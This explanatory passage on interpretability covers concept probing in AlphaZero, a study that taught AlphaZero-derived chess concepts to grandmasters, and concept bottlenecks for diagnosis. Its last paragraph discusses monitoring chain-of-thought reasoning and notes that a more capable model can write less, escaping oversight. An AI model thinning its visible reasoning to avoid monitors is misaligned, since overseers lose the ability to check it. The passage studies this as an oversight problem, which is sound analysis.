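McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network at many stages of its training. They took most of their concepts, such as material and king safety, from Stockfish's old hand-written formula. For each concept, they tested whether a simple weighted sum of the activity in one layer,

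w·z + b

could predict the concept's value in new positions. Here z is the layer's activity, and w and b are numbers fitted to other positions. Many concepts that the untrained network did not represent well became easy to predict as it learned to play.

So a system trained without human knowledge does not necessarily learn concepts that are foreign to people. People and AlphaZero play the same game, and counting material is useful to both. But the method can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Finding a concept in the network also does not show that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves.

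### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for concepts that people did not already have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* describes how they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. They looked for a direction v in the network's activity, using as few units as possible, such that

v·z(preferred) ≥ v·z(rejected)

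at each point along the lines. A direction that satisfies this captures something that AlphaZero's choice favours.

Most of the directions found this way are of no use to a person, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions, and only if it fitted AlphaZero's own games better than games between people. Four leading grandmasters then took part in an experiment with three stages:

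1. They solved puzzles based on the concepts, without help.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

All four grandmasters did better on the new puzzles than at the start. This is encouraging, since they had spent their lives studying chess and still learned something from AlphaZero, which trained without human games. But four people is a tiny sample, and the study compared the players only with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement could come from getting used to puzzles of this type. The grandmasters also learned from examples, without a definition in words, so it is hard to know whether they acquired AlphaZero's concept or a similar one of their own.

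### Choosing where to pay

Teaching people AlphaZero's concepts does not affect how well it plays, but the people have to do the work of learning them. This experiment needed some of the world's best players, a game in which they could test each idea on a board, and a filter that removed concepts that were too hard to teach. A hospital could not ask its doctors to study thousands of new concepts each time it updated a diagnostic system.

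A concept bottleneck is better suited to that hospital. It lets a doctor check and correct a particular decision, which a general understanding of the system would not. That may be worth a loss of two to four percentage points, and on the knee X-rays there was no loss. The bottleneck is a poor choice for discovering something new, because the list of concepts limits the system to distinctions that people already make. As ordinary networks improve, their lead over bottleneck systems on such tasks is likely to grow unless people keep extending the list. Studying what freely trained networks have learned is one way to find concepts to add.

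Chains of thought need neither a fixed list nor expert students, but they are the least secure of these methods because a more capable model can simply write less. Developers can delay this by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI's 2025 study found that such a model can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. This takes more computation, sometimes slightly reduces ability, and may make the user wait longer. The expense should fall as computation keeps getting cheaper, but the option exists only for tasks that the smaller model can do at all.
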